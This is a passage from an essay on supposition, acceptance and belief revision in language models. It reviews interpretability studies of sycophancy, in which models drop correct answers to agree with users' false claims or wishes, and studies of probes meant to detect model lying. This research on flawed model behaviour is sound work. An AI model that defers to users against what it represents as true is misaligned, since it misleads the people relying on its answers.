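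This helps when a prompt to a language model calls for subjunctive supposition, as "Imagine that Gustave Eiffel had built his tower in Rome" does. If asked about old photographs of the tower beside the Seine, a model that supposes this should answer that there wouldn't be any. A model that had come to believe the travel guide would have to explain the photographs, perhaps as fakes or as pictures of a replica. But the guide states its claim as a present fact, so any supposition it prompts is indicative, and indicative supposition is much harder to tell from belief.

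### The same answer inside the frame

Conditionalisation is also the standard rule for learning. If a person becomes certain of S and learns nothing else relevant, her new credence in X should equal her old c(X | S). Indicatively supposing S gives her the same number. In theory, a supposer and a learner therefore answer questions about X identically while the supposition is in force. When a question falls outside the supposition, the supposer returns to her old c(X), while the learner keeps her new credence.

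We can put numbers on the ferry example. Let q be "the ferry isn't running today" and h be "there is a queue at the bridge". Suppose the father's credences are

P(q) = 0.001, P(h | q) = 0.95 and P(h | not q) = 0.01.

His daughter asks, "If the ferry isn't running, will there be a queue at the bridge?" Inside this frame his credence in a queue is 0.95. Then his wife, who is planning the actual journey, asks whether they should expect a queue. Her question is outside the frame, so he uses

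P(h) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.011.

His daughter's question had no effect on this figure, however vividly he pictured the queue.

Now suppose that a neighbour tells him the ferry isn't running. On days when this is true, the neighbour says so with probability 0.9, and on days when it is false, he says so with probability 0.01. By Bayes' theorem,

P(q | he says so) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083.

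If the neighbour's remark bears on the queue only through what it indicates about the ferry, the father's credence in a queue becomes

0.95 × 0.083 + 0.01 × 0.917 ≈ 0.088.

The neighbour is right far more often than chance, and his remark should make a cancellation seem about 80 times as likely as before. The father should still expect the ferry to run, because cancellations are so rare that most of the neighbour's reports of them are false alarms.

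We can vary the source and keep everything else the same. The ferry company might also announce 90 percent of cancellations but give a false alarm only once in 10,000 normal days. A radio station might play a song with the line "the ferry's not running today" equally often whether or not the ferry is running.

| What the father does or hears | Credence that the ferry isn't running | Credence in a queue |
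|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Supposes it isn't running, inside the frame | 1 | 0.95 |
| Supposes it isn't running, outside the frame | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Hears it from the neighbour | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| Hears it from the ferry company | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hears it in the song | 0.001 | 0.011 |

Belief revision, unlike supposition, depends on how credible the source is. Whether a child or a harbourmaster asks the father "what if the ferry isn't running?", his answer under that supposition is 0.95. If the harbourmaster's question also makes him suspect that something is wrong, he has learned from the fact that she asked, which is separate from supposing that the ferry isn't running.

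How far a language model revises its beliefs should depend on the source in the same way. After reading a passage of doubtful origin, a model that revised sensibly would often end up with an intermediate degree of belief, as the father does at 0.088. A model that answers "Rome" with full confidence whatever the source is behaving more like someone who supposes the passage is true, or who only complies with it.

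An intermediate probability doesn't prove revision either, because people can suppose things in part. Gebharter and colleagues describe partial supposition, in which a person raises her credence in a claim to some level below certainty and adjusts her other credences to match. If the daughter had said, "Suppose there's an 8.3 percent chance that the ferry isn't running", the father would also have arrived at 0.088. But she would have had to give him the 8.3 percent, whereas in the neighbour's case he worked it out from how reliable the neighbour is.

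### Do people follow the theory?

Some philosophers think supposing and learning need different rules even in formal theory. *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* describes them as distinct mental processes. Bonanno (2026), in *Supposing and learning*, argues that AGM can be read as a theory of supposition and that some of its axioms don't suit belief change in response to information. As *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* presents it, AGM requires the revised set of beliefs to include the new claim. This is reasonable for supposing, since a person who won't take the claim as given isn't supposing it. It

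 describes learning from other people poorly, because a person can hear a claim from a neighbour and not believe it.

Experiments with people also show a gap where the theory predicts none. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) showed Princeton students a deck of 20 cards, each with a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The students then drew a card without looking at it. Some saw one half, such as the dog, and estimated the probability that the square was green. Others saw neither half and estimated the same probability supposing that the animal was a dog. Compared with the deck's actual make-up, the estimates were off by an average of 0.09 for students who saw half the card and 0.16 for those who only supposed. With new decks, the errors were 0.13 and 0.21.

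In a third experiment, the students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a certain state in the 1992 presidential election. One group first watched the experimenter look up the result in another state, while a second group only supposed that result. The first group gave an average probability of 0.64 that the two results matched. The second gave 0.53, hardly different from the 0.51 of a control group that heard nothing about another state. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students who only supposed the result may have failed to imagine what it would be like to believe it.

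The groups had only 20 students each, but the direction of the result is clear enough to matter. The theory requires an ideal reasoner to respond identically inside the frame, and these students reacted too weakly to what they supposed. A language model might also react too weakly, or too strongly. If a model reacted less strongly to "suppose that p" than to a report of p, a researcher couldn't conclude from this alone that the report had changed the model's beliefs, since the model might just be bad at supposing.

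### "It's raining and I don't believe it"

Even an ideal reasoner answers questions about its own beliefs differently when it supposes something than when it learns it.

"It's raining and I don't believe that it's raining" could easily be true, but it would be odd for anyone to believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore made such sentences famous. Supposing one, however, isn't odd. Swanson gives the example of someone deciding whether to look for an umbrella. If it's raining and she doesn't accept that it is, she will leave without one and get wet. If it isn't raining and she accepts that it is, she will waste a little time looking. Getting wet is worse, so she looks. To plan for mistakes like these, she has to suppose both something about the weather and that she is wrong about it.

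A careless statement of the Ramsey test treats supposing p as coming to believe it. In *Ramsey + Moore = God*, Chalmers and Hájek consider a version on which you should accept "if p, then q" when you would accept q if you accepted p. A rational person who accepts p and considers whether she believes p will accept that she does. She should therefore accept every conditional of the form "if p, then I believe p", which amounts to thinking that she knows everything. By a similar argument, she should accept "if I believe p, then p", and so think that she is never wrong. Yet it is sensible to say, "If my business partner is cheating me, I'll never realise it", a kind of example that philosophers credit to Richmond Thomason.

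Chalmers and Hájek point out that conditional probability avoids the problem. Suppose a woman thinks that she would notice only one cheating partner in ten. Her probability of noticing, given that her partner is cheating, is 0.1, so she can accept the conditional "If he is cheating, I haven't realised it". If she actually learned that he was cheating, her probability of having realised it would be 1. The two probabilities differ because learning p normally also teaches us that we have learned it, whereas supposing p adds only p. Swanson keeps the Ramsey test and gets the same result by distinguishing between what a person accepts in order to reason from the supposition and what she accepts because she notices herself supposing.

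A user could therefore ask a model, "Suppose that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but you're still convinced that it's in Paris. Where would you send a tourist?" The right answer is Paris, even though the tourist wouldn't find the tower there. A model that couldn't keep a supposed fact apart from its supposed opinion would get this wrong. A right answer would show that the model can handle suppositions of this form, but not how it had treated the travel guide, which never mentions the model's opinions.

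### A separate workspace for pretence

The rules so far describe what someone who supposes something should conclude, but not how a mind reaches that conclusion. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied that question through children's pretend play. In an experiment by Alan Leslie, two-year-olds "filled" two toy cups with pretend tea. The experimenter then turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back. When asked which cup was empty, all ten children pointed to the one he had turned over, although both had been empty throughout.

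Gendler's *On the relation between pretense and belief* (2003) names two features of games of pretend. Mirroring means that events in the game follow the patterns of real ones, so a child who tips the teapot over the table expects the table to become wet in the game. Quarantining means that the effects stay in the game, so she doesn't expect the table to feel wet when she touches it. A theory of pretense has to explain how children do both at once.

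In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich propose that the mind has a Possible World Box, a workspace for representing how things would be under some assumption, alongside a Belief Box and a Desire Box. A game of pretend begins when a child puts a starting premise, such as "we are having a tea party", into the workspace. Her ordinary beliefs go in too, since she needs to know what people do with cups. An updating mechanism then removes or alters whatever conflicts with the premise, and she draws inferences from what is left. This process is close to a working model of Stalnaker's version of the Ramsey test.

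Nichols and Stich think mirroring occurs because the workspace uses the same inference and updating mechanisms we use when we learn something new. In their theory, these mechanisms can work in both the workspace and the Belief Box because supposed and believed representations are in the same "code", so "the cup is empty" has the same form and gets its meaning in the same way in either one. *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011) traces this single-code idea to Leslie. The theory needs no extra explanation for quarantining, because the premise never enters the Belief Box.

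The child does take from the workspace a belief about what would happen if the premise were true, and this belief guides her play. She wants to behave roughly, but not exactly, as she would if there were tea. Nichols and Stich asked college students to pretend that they were at home alone and heard a noise in the basement. One woman picked up a real telephone and dialled 911, after making sure that the call wouldn't go through. She reasoned about the burglar thoroughly enough to go to the phone, but throughout she acted on her belief that there was no burglar.

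### Or only beliefs about what would happen

Langland-Hassan, in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*, thinks the workspace is unnecessary. On his view, imagining that p is judging what would probably happen if p, and these judgements are ordinary beliefs. Someone who pretends that p uses these beliefs to act in ways that would be appropriate if p.

On his account of the tea party, the child sees that the experimenter is starting a game and wants to join in. She sees the experimenter act as if he were pouring tea, and she believes that if he had poured tea, both cups would now be full. When he overturns the green cup, she uses her knowledge that liquid runs out of overturned cups. She infers that, had the tea been real, overturning the green cup would have emptied it and left the second cup full. So when he asks for the empty cup, she points to the green one. She never thinks "the other cup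 is full". Her thoughts about full cups are all conditionals, which she believes outright. They don't conflict with her knowledge that both cups are dry, so nothing needs to be quarantined.

On this view, hypothetical reasoning works the same way. Someone might wonder what would happen if the Chicago Cubs won the World Series. He recalls what usually happens when teams win it and concludes that if the Cubs win, there will probably be a parade. He does this without representing the Cubs as having won.

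Langland-Hassan denies that we have to imagine the Cubs winning to discover the conditional. He argues that picturing the win doesn't help someone who knows nothing about what winning teams do, and that someone who does know can use that knowledge directly. Classical logic gives him some support, because whenever q follows from p together with some background beliefs, "if p, then q" follows from the background beliefs alone. Each piece of reasoning in the Possible World Box therefore has a counterpart that consists only of beliefs with an "if" attached, at least for the simple conditionals of classical logic.

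So we also can't tell from the child's pointing which theory is right. Langland-Hassan argues mainly from simplicity, since his rivals already grant that pretenders have conditional beliefs. He accepts that the mind could contain a workspace it doesn't strictly need, and he leaves aside other evidence his rivals cite, such as the emotions people feel about imagined events. His paper makes a good case that pretence doesn't require a separate attitude, but it doesn't settle whether people or language models have one anyway.

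### When quarantine fails

People don't always keep what they imagine separate from what they believe. Liao and Gendler review experiments on readers of fiction. In one, Deborah Prentice and her colleagues put false statements into a story, such as the claim that most forms of mental illness are contagious, and people who read the story became more inclined to believe them. Other researchers found that a narrative influenced people's beliefs about as much when it was labeled a television drama as when it was labeled a news broadcast.

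The leaks have limits. Readers of fantasy novels don't come to believe in dragons. Players of a video game that included armed robbery gave higher estimates of how common armed robbery is, but their estimates for assault, rape and murder didn't change. In another study, the effect was smaller among people who had first thought about television as a possible influence on their beliefs. One explanation Liao and Gendler discuss is that people accept what they read by default and seldom make the extra effort needed to reject it while enjoying a story.

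*Belief and pretense* (2006), a reply to Gendler, argues that such cases, which philosophers call imaginative contagion, should affect our view of how people form beliefs. They also complicate the ferry calculation, because a real father who heard the song on the radio all morning might start to feel uneasy about the ferry, even though in theory the song leaves his credence at 0.001.

Contagion would also complicate experiments on models. Suppose a model reads a novel that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then, in an unrelated task, books a ticket to Rome for a tourist who wants to see the tower. The model has used the claim outside the novel, which looks like a change of belief, but the novel gave it no good reason to change its belief. If the model is as likely to book Rome after reading the novel as after reading a careful reference work that makes the same claim, it is more likely to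 have carried over a supposition than to have changed its belief.

### What a probe would pick up

The dispute over the workspace affects how we should read a truth probe. Think of each state as having a content, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and a status, such as believed or supposed. Consider a probe that reads content but not status. Its score then depends only on what the model represents, so

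score(content, believed) = score(content, supposed).

If Nichols and Stich's account also held for language models, a model would use the same code for a statement whether it believed the statement or only supposed it. A probe trained only on plain true and false statements would never have had to tell the two apart. That would explain why a high score for "the tower is in Rome" after the travel guide fits revision and supposition equally well.

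A model that supposed in the way Langland-Hassan describes would instead have conditional beliefs, such as "if the tower is in Rome, it is near the Tiber", and no state that represented the tower as being in Rome. An ideal probe would score that conditional high and "the tower is in Rome" low, so a high score for the bare claim would be evidence of revision.

But the conditional contains the words "the tower is in Rome", and the probe would have to avoid responding to that part alone. As Langland-Hassan notes, believing something that contains a claim isn't the same as believing the claim. Someone who believes that it isn't raining doesn't also believe that it is. The probes that failed on sentences with "not" failed on a simpler case of this problem. So a high score for "Rome" could mean that the model had revised its belief, or that the probe had responded to one clause of the conditional.

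Looking for "Paris" with a content probe isn't a safe test either. On the workspace theory, a supposer still has the old belief alongside the supposed one, so the probe might find both, whereas a model that had revised its belief would no longer hold the old one. But the revised model could still represent "the tower is in Paris" as the claim that the travel guide contradicts, just as the woman who now walks to the new bakery remembers where the old one was.

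If a model's activations encode whether something is supposed or believed, a second probe might read this directly. The workspace theory doesn't guarantee that they do. Nichols and Stich stress that their boxes are not places in the brain. Putting a state in a box means describing how it interacts with the rest of the mind, for example whether it leads a person to let a call to the police go through. In a model, the corresponding difference might lie in which later computations use the state, and only a causal intervention could reveal that.

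## Going along with a claim without believing it

The typist who copied "31 June" neither believed the date nor reasoned from it, so she is a clear case of compliance. People also go along with claims in other ways, and each would look different inside a model. Copying, obeying and deferring all fit the earlier definition of compliance. Acceptance is distinct but similar, and it can produce the same answers.

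### Copying, obeying, deferring and accepting

Copying means reproducing a string from the prompt. A typist can copy a letter in a language she can't read. A model might similarly answer "Rome" if some of its attention heads just copied the word from a passage in the prompt. Its answer would then depend on which words the prompt contains, not on who wrote them or why.

Obeying means following an instruction about what to output. A quiz host may notice that her card wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and read it out anyway. A user gives a model a similar job by writing "Answer only from the passage", and a question that follows a passage may work as the same instruction without those words. If the model is obeying, its answer should change when the instruction changes.

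Deferring means agreeing in order to please someone. A dinner guest hears his host call the wine a Burgundy, knows it's a Rioja, and nods. On the drive home he tells his wife it was a Rioja, so what he says depends on who is listening.

Accepting a claim means using it as a working premise for practical reasons. A caterer expects about 60 of a wedding's 80 invited guests to come, but she plans for 80 because running out of food would be worse than having some left over. She uses 80 to work out how many chairs and waiters to hire. If a friend asked her to bet on the turnout, she would still bet on 60.

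The caterer reasons from her premise, so acceptance isn't compliance in the strict sense. This section includes it because it could explain the same answer. For example, if a user is compiling an index to the travel guide, a model has a good reason to list the Eiffel Tower under Rome, whatever it believes about the tower's location.

### Why acceptance is neither belief nor supposition

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that we are guided by other attitudes besides the beliefs and desires in the usual picture of action. The essay, reprinted in *Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1999), starts from how people plan. We make partial plans and fill in the details later, and the details have to be consistent with each other and with our beliefs. This rules out many options before we compare them.

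Bratman argues that what we take for granted while planning can differ from what we believe. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to take a claim for granted in one context and not in another. We may also add claims we don't believe and leave out some of our beliefs, as the caterer leaves out her view that 20 guests will stay at home.

In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter builds on this account and contrasts acceptance with belief. Beliefs respond to evidence more or less automatically, and we can't adopt one just because it would be useful. They also don't normally vary with context. It would be odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. However, a lawyer can choose to accept in the courtroom that her client is innocent, and not accept it at brunch with her friends.

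Bratman also denies that acceptance is "mere supposition or mere pretence". When we suppose something, we usually want to find out what would follow from it, whereas the caterer acts on her premise and has to pay for 80 meals. Soter points out that she can easily suppose that there are angry elephants outside her apartment and think through the consequences. Accepting it would be much harder, because she would have to let it govern her actions, attention and reactions. Swanson describes the standard analysis, on which supposing is temporarily accepting, but that analysis uses "accept" in a broader sense that doesn't require this.

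The earlier test, in which a model shows that it has revised its belief by booking a ticket to Rome, can't by itself distinguish belief from acceptance. A model that had only accepted the travel guide as a basis for planning the trip would book the same ticket. Evidence against the guide should undo a belief, while the model should drop an accepted premise once the trip is planned.

### A gate on the old belief

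According to Soter, beliefs guide our thinking by default, so someone who accepts a claim she doesn't believe has to notice where her actual belief is about to have an effect, and block it. In Soter's example, a person accepts that her friend will be on time for lunch, though she still believes he will probably be late, as he usually is. She might arrive a few minutes early, make no other lunch plans, and stop herself from thinking about the times he kept her waiting.

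Soter calls this gating. Once a person has blocked a belief, something else has to guide her thinking. A father who believes his child has lied may go back to treating the child as he did before he saw the evidence. Someone who believes Joe stole some money may go further and proceed as if Amy had stolen it, which Soter calls "gating plus substitution".

Soter takes her mechanism for acceptance from research on how people regulate their emotions. Some strategies stop an emotion from arising, for example by avoiding the situation that would cause it. Others leave the emotion in place and suppress its effects, as when someone keeps a straight face while eating a friend's bad cooking. Soter thinks acceptance suppresses the effects of a belief in the same way. This takes effort, so a tired or distracted person may slip back into relying on what they believe. Someone who never slipped could reason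 and act exactly like a person who believed the accepted claim, and only the process behind their behaviour would differ.

Her account is about people, but we can work out what it would predict for a model. As a simplification, suppose that the model's final preference for "Paris" over "Rome" is

preference = *g* · *b* − *r*,

where *b* is the strength of the stored answer "Paris", *r* is the pull of "Rome" from the prompt, and *g* is how far the gate is open, from 0 to 1. The model answers "Paris" if the result is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. Without the travel guide, let *g* = 1, *b* = 4 and *r* = 0, so the preference is 4. The guide could bring it down to −1 in several ways, and a researcher could tell some of them apart by adding 4 to *b* and seeing what happens.

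| Effect of the travel guide | *g* | *b* | *r* | Preference | Preference after adding 4 to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It closes the gate | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| It stops "Paris" from forming | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| It makes "Rome" the stronger rival | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 3 |

If a gate is blocking the old answer, a probe can still find that answer, but strengthening it doesn't change the output. Finding the old answer doesn't by itself show that there is a gate, because a probe can also find it when another answer simply scores higher. Copying doesn't require a gate, since "Rome" only has to score higher than "Paris".

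A closed gate would be evidence against revision, because the model would still hold the belief it had supposedly given up. But it wouldn't be enough to identify acceptance. The dinner guest also keeps himself from voicing a belief, and Soter suggests that supposition might involve more limited gating that affects only a person's inferences.

### Does the right answer form before the model agrees?

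Researchers can look for this pattern in sycophancy, which here means agreement with a user's false claim. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. They asked each question once on its own and once with a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time. This figure includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so some of the agreement did not involve overriding knowledge.

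To see when the preference for the wrong answer appeared, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens. This method takes the state at an intermediate layer and applies the network's final step to it, as if the network had stopped there. It gives each option *x* a raw score, or logit, *l*ₓ. They converted the logits into a decision score:

DS(*x*) = (*l*ₓ − *l*_min) / (*l*_max − *l*_min + *ε*),

where *l*_min and *l*_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If options A to D have logits of 2, 5, 1 and 3, their decision scores are 0.25, 1, 0 and 0.5. The leading option scores almost exactly 1 however narrow its lead, so the score tells us more about the ranking than about how strong the preference is.

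In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's wrong answer had much of an advantage in the first ten layers, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The two conditions separated between about layers 16 and 19, with the correct answer gaining the advantage when the opinion was absent and the user's wrong answer gaining it when the opinion was present.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far apart the two runs were at each layer, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

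D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*) / Q(*x*)).

P and Q are the probabilities that the logit lens gives without and with the opinion. The divergence is 0 when they are identical. If there were only two options and the opinion changed their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence would be about 0.53. In the experiment, it stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply near the end, after the decision scores had already separated. Wang and colleagues put Llama's peak at around layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another.

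They then used activation patching at layer 32. Putting the state from the plain question into the run with the opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36 percent, and the opposite patch raised agreement on the plain question to 47 percent. Layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so this shows, as expected, that the final state carries the choice, but it reveals little about how the model arrived at it.

Wang and colleagues describe these results as an override of what the model had learned, which fits a gate or a stronger rival. But they also observe that when the user gives an opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer. This points to a different explanation, in which the answer never forms, which is more like avoiding an emotion than hiding it.

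The decision scores give some support to the second explanation. Even without an opinion, the correct answer had no clear lead until about layer 16, which is also where the opinion began to have an effect, so there was little earlier preference to override. However, the logit lens detects an answer only once it is in a form the final step can read. The correct answer might have been present at layer 12 in some other form, and both the decision score and the KL divergence would have missed it.

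In the experiment, models agreed more when the user stated a belief in the first person than when the prompt reported someone else's belief, by an average of 13.6 percent. Deference can explain this difference, since only the first-person prompt gives the model a chance to agree with the user. Both prompts name the same option, so copying alone can't explain it.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against copying. After a model answered a question correctly, the user replied only that this didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. Gemma-3-4B then switched to a wrong answer in 40.7 percent of cases and Llama 3.2 3B in 51.7 percent, although the user had offered no alternative to copy.

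### Looking for the signal that the user is wrong

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tested more directly whether a model registers the user's mistake. In each of twelve open-weight models, Pandey identified the attention heads whose output differed most between prompts where the user's opinion was wrong and prompts where it was right. In the typical model, about two thirds of these heads were also among the top heads for distinguishing true statements from false ones when no user had expressed a view.

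Setting the shared heads' output to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 percent. Its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed, from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that these models detect the error in a false claim even when they agree with it.

The heads clearly help the model reject false claims, but the conclusion goes beyond that. Gemma rejected the false claim 72 percent of the time before Pandey changed anything, and the comparison averaged over all the prompts with a wrong opinion. The signal could therefore have come entirely from cases where the model rejected the claim. A gate requires the signal to be present when the model agrees with the false claim, so the useful comparison is between cases where the user is wrong and the model agrees, and cases where the user is wrong and the model disagrees.

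*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that repeats a user's correct sum, such as 18 − 12 = 6, from one that repeats a wrong sum. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues could steer these two kinds of agreement independently. This suggests that going along with a false claim involves a different internal state from agreeing with a true one, but it doesn't show that a model repeating a wrong sum still represents the correct one and keeps it out of its answer.

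Genadi and colleagues compared models that gave in with models that held firm, and found that the direction separating them overlapped little with directions earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. The most influential heads attended especially to the user's expressions of doubt. A gate would need a similar process, one that responds to the user and is separate from the record of what is true. But such a process could also stop the correct answer from forming.

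Pandey's comparison of Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B is also suggestive. The models have the same pre-trained base, but Llama 3.3 has newer post-training. Agreement with false claims fell from 39 percent in Llama 3.1 to 3.5 percent in Llama 3.3, while most of the shared heads stayed the same. Opening a gate could explain the drop, but so could weakening the influence of the user's answer.

Lying on instruction and sycophancy may rely on some of the same parts of a network. Pandey ranked the attention heads in seven models by their importance to each behavior, and the correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But both tasks involve a false statement, so the overlap may come from detecting the falsehood rather than from a shared reason for going along with it.

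Deference may not be a single thing either. Baez and colleagues trained probes to detect when a model gave in to a user on a factual question, then tested them on conversations in which the model adopted the user's opinion. The AUROC was 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B but only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the two kinds of deference look much the same inside Gemma but quite different inside Llama.

### Pleasing the user or updating on what they say

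A common explanation for sycophancy is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings teaches a model to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think this overstates the user's role. They suggest that models revise their answers in response to all sorts of information in the prompt, and that sycophancy happens when they give too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

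One study tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on questions that each model could answer correctly, adding a sentence that favoured a tempting wrong option and varying its stated source. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools most often, then the user, then an unnamed third party. They were also more likely to adopt a source's answer when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for that source (20, 50 or 90 percent).

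In another test, the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they more often switched to the one from the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy. Copying doesn't predict this preference, because both answers appear in the prompt, and deference predicts the opposite preference. The models behaved more like the father in the ferry example, who trusts the ferry company more than his neighbour.

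This sensitivity to sources meets one of the conditions for belief revision, so some of what researchers call sycophancy may not be compliance. But the prompts required only the letter of an option, so the results can't show whether the new answer carried over to other questions. A model could also have learned that when an exercise quotes a textbook, the textbook's answer is usually the one to give. It would then only be complying, even though its answers depended on the quality of the source.

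Wang and colleagues found much less sensitivity to authority. Agreement changed by no more than 4.4 percent in any of their models when users described themselves as experts rather than beginners. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Shapira and colleagues also tested two of the same small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both moved further towards a wrong answer when it came from a reliable source than when it came from the user. Users who vouch for their own expertise may be less convincing than an independent reference.

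To test for deference, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Both versions of the prompt said that only factual correctness would affect the score. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. The models had tracked who would see the answer, since they could answer questions about it and used it in a side task where one choice earned points only if the response reached the user.

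This is good evidence that the models weren't behaving like the dinner guest, who changes his story once the host is out of earshot. But it doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing. If training rewarded agreement often enough, a model might agree even when there is nobody to please.

Some of the study's other results are hard to explain as updating. When the user only expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer in 58 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. A user's wish is not evidence about a science question, so these cases look more like deference, or obedience to a thinly disguised request.

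The effect of wishes also fell more than the effect of stated beliefs when a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, warned against sycophancy. In Llama, one such prompt cut the effect of wishes from 57.7 to 4.3 percent, but the effect of stated beliefs only from 57.4 to 21.8 percent. In Qwen, the same prompt cut the effect of wishes from 73.6 to 41.8 percent and the effect of stated beliefs from 51.3 to 48.3 percent.

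Shapira and colleagues also used examples of sycophancy to pick out 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of these two models that seemed to support it, and set them to zero. In Llama, users' doubts and wrong suggestions then changed a correct answer 37.5 percent of the time, down from 57.4 percent. The altered models also responded less to reliable sources, even when the source was right and the model had been wrong. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. The altered models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

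The weights that support sycophancy therefore have other functions too. They may help a model update its beliefs, or they may make it more likely to give whatever answer the prompt points to, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Copying a named option can't fully explain the result, because removing the weights also reduced the effect of doubts that offered no alternative, though only slightly in Llama.

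We can't learn much about acceptance from these experiments, because the models had to answer factual questions, which gave them no practical reason to proceed from a claim they thought was false. Writing the index to the travel guide would give them one. A model that listed the Eiffel Tower under Rome in the index, but told the same user to go to Paris to see it, would be accepting the claim for the index without believing it, as the lawyer does in court.

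## What a truth probe measures when the context contradicts the facts

Researchers often have only one answer from a model, but they can still apply a truth probe to the activations behind it. The probe will give "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" a score, but what that score measures depends on which properties varied independently in the probe's training examples.

### Five things a truth score could track

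Researchers label "Paris is in France" as true because it is factually correct. But the sentence is also the expected answer to a geography question, what most writers believe, and a more likely string of words than "Paris is in Japan". And it is true given the context, since nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

Separating these properties requires prompts that do more than state plain facts. The table shows whether "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" or "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should score higher, depending on what the score tracks. The last column is for a story in which a character called Marco thinks the tower is in Rome and the narrator points out that he is wrong.

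| What the score tracks | No passage | After the travel guide | No guide, but a request to name the wrong city | After the story about Marco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual truth | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Truth given the context | Paris | Rome | Paris | Paris |
| The answer the task calls for | Paris | Rome | Rome | Paris |
| What some speaker believes | Paris | Rome | Paris | Rome, if the speaker is Marco |
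| Likelihood of the words | Paris | Probably Rome | Probably Rome | Unclear |

The first row assumes that the model has kept its old belief. A probe has access only to what the model represents, so at best it reads what the model takes to be actually true. If the guide had changed the model's belief, the first row would also have "Rome" in the second column, and all five readings would agree. A higher score for "Paris" would be more informative than a higher score for "Rome", because only the first reading clearly predicts it.

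The fourth row also matters in practice. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many probes fail when a model plays a character whose beliefs contradict reality.

Early studies found that probes and answers sometimes disagreed even when the context contained no misleading passage. Asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 while a probe puts the chance that "yes" is correct at only 0.1. Some researchers compared such cases to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) sorted the disagreements in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, by how confident the probe and the model were. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common in only one of three question sets, and the probe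 also made many errors in that set.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) doubted that the probes of the time measured belief at all. They reported the failures on negated sentences described earlier and argued that such methods would probably fail even if models had beliefs. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replied that the failures came from weak models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trend with model strength is clear, although the bar for success was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted.

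This reply does not resolve the conceptual objection. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture the overlap between what is true and what people widely believe. They also found that probes trained on plain facts could pick out correct answers to questions about a supplied passage, so the probes seem to track truth given the context. However, the passages are mostly accurate, so the correct answers are usually true of the world as well.

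### Changing a premise and watching the conclusion

To separate actual truth from truth given the context, a researcher has to change the information that the context gives about a fact. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) does this with pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. In one data set, the premises are school science facts, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", and the hypothesis is an answer to a related question, such as when New York has its shortest days. In the other, the premise describes a picture that the model can't see. For example, the premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet".

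The prompt calls each premise either correct or incorrect. Let *p*₀ be the probability that a probe gives the hypothesis with no premise, *p*₊ the probability after the prompt affirms the premise, and *p*₋ the probability after the prompt denies it. Two of the study's error scores are

E3 = max((*p*₋ − *p*₀) / (*p*₊ − *p*₀), 0)

E4 = |*p*₋ − *p*₊| / |*p*₊ − *p*₀|.

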